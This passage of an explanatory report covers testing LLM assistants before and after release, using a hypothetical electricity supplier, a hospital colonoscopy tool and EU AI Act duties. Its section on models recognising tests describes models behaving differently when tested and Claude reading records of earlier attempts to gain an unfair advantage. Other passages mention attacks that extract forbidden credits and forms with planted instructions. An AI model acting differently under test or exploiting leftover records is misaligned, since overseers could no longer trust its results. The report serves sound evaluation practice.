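They also warn that a perfect score does not mean zero risk, because model outputs vary between runs, new attacks appear and graders make mistakes. They add that a poor score does not always rule out release, since a company can reduce the risk in other ways, such as requiring users to log in.

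Before the supplier releases an assistant with a poor score, it should name the safeguard it is relying on and check that the safeguard addresses the failures the test found. For example, a login may well deter people who would abuse a chatbot, but it doesn't stop the chatbot from quoting an honest customer the wrong exit fee.

### Results that lead to no action

Many teams do nothing with their evaluation results. Of the 19 practitioners van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, 17 had trouble turning results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap.

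One practitioner asked what her company would do if its product scored 0.5 for groundedness. The best answer she got was "we'll monitor for trends". When she asked whether the company would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody replied. Another practitioner described results that arrived late in development, when colleagues preferred to release the product and deal with the problems later. He said nobody ever invested in fixing them.

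van der Maden and colleagues give two main reasons for the gap. Some results are too vague, such as a user's comment that a chatbot seemed patronising, which does not tell the team whether to change the instructions, the persona or the length of the answers. Other results are precise but have many possible causes. One practitioner said that a score of 4.6 out of ten was little help in improving a product if he did not know what had caused it.

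In the groundedness case, the company also had not agreed whether a score of 0.5 should stop a release. Even if the engineers had known exactly why the score was 0.5, that would not have settled the question, but an agreement before the test could have.

The researchers recommend planning for this from the start. For each component, the team writes down its most likely failure, how to detect it and what to adjust. When a test fails, the team changes one thing at a time, measures the effect and records whether it kept the change. These recommendations come from related research and the habits of teams that seemed to be succeeding, but nobody has tested whether they close the gap.

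Changing one thing at a time can also mislead a team when a failure has two causes. Suppose the supplier's document store contains two copies of last year's tariff sheet. Deleting only one copy leaves the wrong answers unchanged, so an engineer who restored the first before deleting the second would conclude that neither caused them.

### Testing components at Changi General Hospital

Component testing is a more direct way to find a cause. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how Softserve used it at Changi General Hospital in Singapore, where a tool summarises colonoscopy reports and recommends when patients should return. The hospital had been using a ready-made score for the quality of the whole summary. Softserve separately tested how the tool extracted eight facts from the reports and how it made a recommendation from them.

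Softserve used about 100 anonymised reports for which medical experts had supplied the correct answers. Together, the results for the two steps help locate the fault:

| Facts | Recommendation | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | None found |
| Correct | Wrong | Applying the guideline |
| Wrong | Wrong | Extracting the facts, and possibly applying the guideline too |
| Wrong | Correct | Extracting the facts, hidden by a correct result |

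At least once, the tool misread a fact and still gave the right recommendation. This can happen because several criteria can lead to the same recommendation. For example, if either the size or the number of a patient's polyps would justify an early return, a wrong count does no harm when the size is correct. The same mistake could be dangerous for another patient, and a test of recommendations alone would have missed it.

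The hospital and Softserve kept the scores confidential. The case study suggests that extracting one fact at a time is much more accurate than extracting all eight together. But it describes the facts extracted one at a time as the reference answers, so the comparison was not independent.

The work took about 30 hours. AI Verify Foundation considers the extra effort of such tests more suitable for high-stakes products. The supplier can limit that effort by examining only failed answers.

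Suppose 12 of 400 tariff answers fail, or 3%. A staff member finds that the judge was wrong about one, which leaves 11. An engineer then gives the model the correct documents by hand, and seven of the 11 answers become correct, so the document search was probably at fault for those seven. Removing an instruction to answer in one sentence corrects three more. In the last case, the model misreads the document. Fixing the search alone should leave four failures in 400, or 1%, which is low enough to pass.

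The engineer should repeat each of these checks a few times, since an answer can change by chance. A fix also has to work beyond the test questions. The Government Digital Service rejects fixes aimed at particular questions because its chatbot draws on hundreds of thousands of pages. If the supplier simply wrote "the exit fee is $75" into the system prompt, the assistant would pass those test cases but could still get other fees wrong. Keeping some questions out of the diagnosis and using them only for the final test would expose this.

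### A decision table for the supplier

Before its final test, the supplier agrees on a passing mark, an action and an owner for each dimension. It chooses the marks itself, and another company could reasonably choose different ones.

| Dimension | Passing mark | Action if the assistant fails | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tariff statements | At most 2% of answers | Staff answer questions about fees until engineers fix the fault | Head of customer service |
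| Advice on medical equipment in power cuts | No confirmed failure in 100 cases | Staff answer all such questions | Head of customer service |
| Bias in credits | A gap of at most 2 points in 1,000 pairs of requests | Staff decide all credits | Head of legal |
| Toxic answers | No confirmed failure on ordinary questions, at most 1% on hostile ones | Engineers adjust the output filter and retest over-refusal | Product manager |
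| Over-refusal | At most 3% of legitimate requests | Engineers revise the system prompt and retest toxicity and attacks | Product manager |
| Forbidden credits | None reaches an account | Engineers switch off the credit tool | Head of security |
| Disclosure of customer data | No confirmed failure | Engineers cut off access to customer records | Head of security |

Each owner has the authority to order the action. If the manager responsible for the launch date owned every row, they would have a reason to excuse failures.

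Suppose the assistant fails only one row, because one of 300 attacks puts a forbidden $50 credit into a test account. The loss is small, but customers could share the attack and repeat it, so the head of security has the credit tool switched off. Staff handle credits until engineers fix the fault and the team repeats the attacks. The assistant can still launch on time to answer questions, but the team first reruns the test cases about credits, because even without the tool the assistant may promise customers money.

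## Comprehensive frameworks and when a company needs one

The supplier's decision table has seven rows, and each covers a failure that somebody had thought of. A comprehensive framework tries to cover all recognised risks, with tests, records and responsibilities for each. What makes it comprehensive is its coverage and not the number of test cases. A set of 5,000 billing questions in English could have all five of these gaps:

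| Coverage | Example of a gap |
|---|---|
| Risks | Nobody has tested whether the assistant discloses customers' data |
| Users and languages | Many customers write in Tamil, but every test case is in English |
| Components | The document search has no test of its own |
| Time | Testing stops on the day of the launch |
| Records | Nobody can say which version passed in March, or who approved it |

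Testing every combination of dimension and language soon takes a lot of time. Six dimensions in three languages, with 30 prompts for each combination, require 540 prompts. Running each prompt three times gives 1,620 answers, which would take one person 81 hours to read at three minutes each.

A company can test every area without testing each one in equal depth. If it lacks the resources to repeat every test, IMDA suggests running the full set once and repeating only a selection, such as the prompts that produced borderline answers. This saves work but can miss intermittent failures, because the team has no reason to repeat a case that happens to pass the first time.

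### What three frameworks ask for

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and sets no passing scores. It has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Most of the testing belongs to "measure", in which organisations choose metrics for their most significant risks and record the risks they will not or cannot measure. They then evaluate qualities such as safety, security and fairness under conditions similar to real use, and monitor the system after release.

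ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, audits and reviews through which an organisation controls its work on AI. Its A.6 controls cover the life cycle of an AI system, including testing, monitoring and logging. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against the standard. The certificate covers the management system, so a certified supplier's assistant could still quote the wrong exit fee.

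Singapore's Starter Kit is also voluntary and covers the tests themselves in much more detail. IMDA says the kit is aligned with the first two parts of NIST's "measure" function and with ISO's A.6 controls. The kit describes testing as only one part of managing risk, so it complements the other two frameworks. A small team could use IMDA's test methods and adopt NIST's practice of listing unmeasured risks. The list might take an afternoon to write.

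### Legal duties to test in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act will make testing compulsory for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the rule: testing must take place before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed it. The National Law Review gives examples of the systems affected:

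| High-risk systems | Examples | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Employment, credit assessment, critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Act requires the provider of a system to test it. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer of a high-risk system must monitor it, assign competent people to oversee it, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. The page lists no general duty for deployers to test before release.

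A company that "deploys" a chatbot in the everyday sense may still be its provider. In an example from *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, a company that builds a customer chatbot on another developer's model and offers it under its own brand is the chatbot's provider. According to Law & More's *Chatbot rules under the EU AI Act*, a business that uses a vendor's ready-made chatbot is usually a deployer. The electricity supplier built its own assistant, so it would probably count as a provider.

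Its assistant is probably not high-risk, however. Electricity supply is critical infrastructure, but that category covers only AI used as a safety component. The European Union has clarified that systems intended solely for user assistance, convenience or service efficiency do not have a safety function. The supplier would have to reconsider this classification if the assistant judged whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, because credit assessment is on the list of high-risk uses.

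High-risk systems already in use when the new rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed significantly.

Providers must already make sure that people know they are talking to a chatbot. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned systems without adequate safeguards if they can foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The provider of an image generator could hardly show that its safeguards work without testing them, but the ban has little effect on a tariff assistant that produces only text.

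The amended Act also now lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as customers' ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in systems that are not high-risk. This is allowed only in exceptional cases, where it is strictly necessary and with safeguards. The supplier probably could not justify it for its paired credit requests, since invented customers serve the same purpose.

So the AI Act does not oblige the supplier to test its assistant before release, but other law gives it good reason to. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's wrong answer under ordinary negligence rules, and industry regulators may impose their own requirements. Singapore's health regulator, for example, has guidance on when software that supports clinical decisions counts as a medical device and falls under its rules.

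### The argument for full coverage

The argument for building a comprehensive framework from the start has four premises:

1. The gravest failures are rare, so a small test will miss them.
2. Stakeholders overlook some risks.
3. Fixing one kind of failure can cause another.
4. Auditors and regulators need records.

A framework can help a team find failures that are rare because the situation seldom arises, but not those that are rare even when it does. Suppose one customer in 2,000 asks about a home ventilator, and the assistant gets 20% of those questions wrong. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about five ventilator questions, with about one answered wrong. If the team instead writes 30 ventilator questions because the framework lists that risk, it is almost certain to see a failure.

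The assistant might instead answer ventilator questions often but get only one in 10,000 wrong. Putting ventilators on a list would not help much, because 30 questions would still almost certainly miss the error. The supplier would need a safeguard, such as passing these customers to staff.

The Australian government's trial gave some support to the claim that stakeholders overlook risks. But published lists also have gaps. IMDA's kit does not yet cover agents, and no general list includes payments for solar power.

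Lists of common attacks can also miss weaknesses particular to a product. IMDA describes how the testing company Advai examined CheckMate, a Singaporean service that checks suspicious messages. Advai began with public sets of attacks, including 300 prompts from one and 100 from another, then added 386 human-written prompts that used role-play, doctored content and subtle changes typical of scams. IMDA concludes that the public sets gave broad coverage but that the tailored prompts were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate. A team that follows a framework therefore still needs someone who knows the product to write some of the attacks.

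The strongest reason to test many dimensions early is that fixing one class of failure may introduce others. IMDA warns that changing the system prompt can have this effect, and advises rerunning the full test set. A stricter prompt, for example, may lead the assistant to refuse credits to customers who deserve them. But a company needs only some test cases on each dimension to catch such side effects, and it can write ten for each within a few days. Sets this small will reveal a large side effect, such as the assistant refusing half of all legitimate requests, but will probably miss a small one.

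The need for records depends on the product. A company covered by Article 9 will have to show that it defined its metrics and thresholds beforehand, and it cannot create that evidence afterwards. Even a small, well-run pipeline produces much of this evidence if the team saves the version tested, the passing threshold, the results and the name of the person who approved the release.

Together, the four premises support broad coverage early on. They do not show that every part needs hundreds of cases from the start, and they allow a team to begin with a few cases for the most common failure while it fills in the rest.

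### Upkeep, paper compliance and false alarms

Large suites take a lot of time to maintain. If the supplier has 400 tariff cases and a new price list changes 150 of the expected answers, updating them at five minutes each takes 12½ hours. If nobody updates them, the grader starts marking correct answers as wrong.

Companies that build everything now may also have to rebuild some of it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that systems following official European standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

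The European Union acknowledges that complying with its AI Act has been a heavier burden than expected, and blames late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. This is evidence that preparing for unfinished rules is burdensome, but we can't infer much from it about the burden of testing.

Paper compliance means having the documents a framework requires without doing the work they describe. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Real evidence would include a named reviewer, the events that make them step in and a record of what they did. Many mid-sized companies also have record-keeping policies but cannot prove that these cover the AI systems they use. The supplier's managers could check for paper compliance by asking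 the owner of each row in the decision table which answer last failed and what the team changed as a result.

More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose a new version of the assistant is exactly as good as the old one, and the team runs 20 independent checks for a decline, each with a 5% chance of failing by luck. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. It would be lower if the checks tended to fail together, for example because they used the same judge. A team that sees a false alarm in most releases may start to ignore every alarm.

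One remedy is to make every check stricter, but strict checks miss more real declines. Another is to repeat any failed check on fresh questions and act only if it fails again. If each original check has an 80% chance of catching a real decline of a certain size, the results are:

| Rule | Releases with a false alarm | Chance of catching the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Act on any failure (5% chance of a false alarm per check) | 64% | 80% |
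| Stricter checks (0.25% chance per check) | 5% | 37% |
| Repeat each failed check on fresh questions | 5% | 64% |

Repeating checks is clearly better than making them stricter, and when nothing has changed it adds an average of only one check per release. It suits gradual measures such as the rate of tariff errors. For a hard gate, the team should investigate every failure, since a confirmed leak of customer data is still real even if the next attempt to reproduce it fails.

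### How a prototype grows

A prototype can grow into a framework as the team turns failures into test cases. Suppose a customer complains that the assistant told her the exit fee did not apply to business accounts. The team adds her question and the correct answer as a test case, and an engineer fixes the fault. Once the assistant passes the case reliably, the team moves it to the regression suite, a set of tests rerun after every change.

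Anthropic recommends keeping the regression suite separate from harder tests meant to guide improvement. The regression suite should have a pass rate near 100%, so that any drop is a warning. The harder tests should start with a low pass rate, because a test that the application always passes can't show further improvement. The video-editing company Descript, for example, regularly runs one suite for quality and another for regressions.

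Google's *Run evaluations*, a guide for developers, suggests a schedule with several layers:

| When | Test cases | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Before each change to the code | 10 to 30 cases graded by rules, and about 30 graded by an LLM judge | All pass |
| Before major releases | About 1,000 fixed cases | No significant drop |
| For each version about to be released | 1,000 cases drawn at random from a large unseen pool | Target scores |
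| Final approval | A small random sample read by people | Reviewers agree with the judge |

Google's 30 core cases consist of eight ordinary inputs, 16 difficult ones and six attacks. Requiring all of them to pass is strict for a system whose answers vary. If the assistant has a 99% chance of passing each case, it will pass all 30 only 74% of the time.

The unseen pool guards against overfitting, which happens when developers adjust the application until it passes familiar questions but does no better on new ones. If the supplier's assistant passes 99% of the fixed cases and 93% of the unseen ones, the second figure better predicts how it will perform with customers. Google suggests using a language model to enlarge the pool. The supplier should also include questions from real calls, because generated questions may resemble the examples used to produce them.

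To save money, Google advises running only the tests that a change could affect. This works when the change is confined to one part of the system, such as the colour of a button. A change to the system prompt or the model can affect every answer, so IMDA's advice to rerun everything is safer in those cases.

The supplier can also agree in advance on events that require new tests:

| Trigger | Example | What the team adds |
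|---|---|---|
| New tool | The assistant can now change payment dates | Forbidden changes, and forms with planted instructions that request them |
| New user group | The supplier takes over a company with Tamil-speaking customers | Cases on every dimension in Tamil, written or checked by native speakers |
| Incident | A customer sees a neighbour's balance | The original question, variations on it, and other ways to reach the same data |
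| New model | The developer withdraws the old one | A full rerun, and a new check of the LLM judge |

As Zhou points out, a developer's update can also change the model without any change to the company's own code, so the team should record the exact model version with every result.

After launch, the team also needs to sample live conversations. If 1% of conversations contain a failure, a random sample of 200 a week has an 87% chance of including at least one. The same sample would include a ventilator question only about once in ten weeks, so staff should read every conversation that contains one. They have to keep these conversations separate from the random sample, because adding conversations chosen for their danger would distort the estimated failure rate. Complaints help too, but Anthropic notes that they are sparse, lean towards severe problems and rarely explain what went wrong.

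Anthropic compares these methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one layer covers the holes in another. If tests before release miss 20% of faults and monitoring misses 30%, 6% get past both, provided the misses are independent. If both layers rely on the same judge that cannot detect a rude answer in Tamil, the second adds little protection against such answers.

### When a model recognises a test

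A test before release is a poor guide to later behaviour if the model recognises the test and acts differently because of it. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study usually recognised an artificial bias test when asked about its purpose, but this does not show that recognising the test made them behave better.

Agents can also use information left over from earlier tests. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the recorded history of previous attempts. Anthropic recommends starting every run in a clean environment.

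If an assistant behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results could easily hide a failure. Suppose testers ask the supplier's assistant for a forbidden credit, and it recognises 80% of their messages as tests. It offers the credit in response to 1% of the messages it recognises and 5% of the rest. The measured rate would be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.8%, but customers who ask for the credit would be offered it 5% of the time, because their messages do not look like tests.

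Whether the model recognises a test matters more for conduct, such as refusing a forbidden request or treating two customers equally, than for tariff questions, because the model can't work out the exit fee from knowing that it is being tested. The supplier can make its tests harder to recognise by basing them on real conversations, with names and other details changed. It can also compare failure rates for the same kind of request before and after launch. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the tests, although customers' questions may simply be harder. The payment tool's limits work whether or not the model thinks it is being tested.

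### The supplier and a hospital

A hospital wants an assistant that summarises patients' histories for staff and advises how urgently each patient needs care. Its situation differs from the supplier's in several ways:

| | Electricity supplier | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Typical serious error | A customer loses $75 | A patient waits too long for treatment |
| Who would notice | The customer, on the next bill | Perhaps nobody, because the patient never sees the advice |
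| Can the company put it right? | Usually, with a refund | Often not |
| EU rules on high-risk AI | Probably do not apply | Likely to apply from August 2028 if the assistant is a medical device |
| Needed before launch | Thorough tariff tests, some cases on every other dimension, and limits on credits and data | Thorough tests of every material risk, patient group and component, with full records |

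The supplier can start with its 30 tariff questions and launch before its framework is complete, as long as staff handle the subjects it has not adequately tested. Waiting for full coverage would delay a useful service to prevent errors that are mostly small and reversible. Leaks of customer data and wrong advice on medical equipment are more serious, so they need thorough tests or firm limits from the first day.

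The hospital can also begin with a few dozen cases, because testing on old, anonymised records puts no patient at risk. Those cases would show whether its definitions and graders work. But the hospital should not let staff rely on the assistant until the framework is complete. If the assistant underrated chest pain in women, an average score could hide the error, and a busy nurse might not catch it.

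Complete coverage doesn't have to take years if the task is narrow. Softserve, for example, tested a colonoscopy tool in about 30 hours. Advising on every kind of patient is a much wider task, so the hospital could launch the summaries first and add the advice later. It would also have to keep its evidence current because, according to Zhou, a significant change in how a regulated product behaves may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator.

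The hospital should also accept more false alarms, because an unnecessary investigation does far less harm than a missed emergency. In the earlier example, the team catches 80% of the declines if it acts on every failed check, compared with 64% if it waits for a second failure.

The supplier would need full coverage before launch, as the hospital does, if its assistant decided which homes got their power back first after a storm, because an error could kill someone who depends on a ventilator. In that role, the assistant could well count as high-risk under the AI Act.
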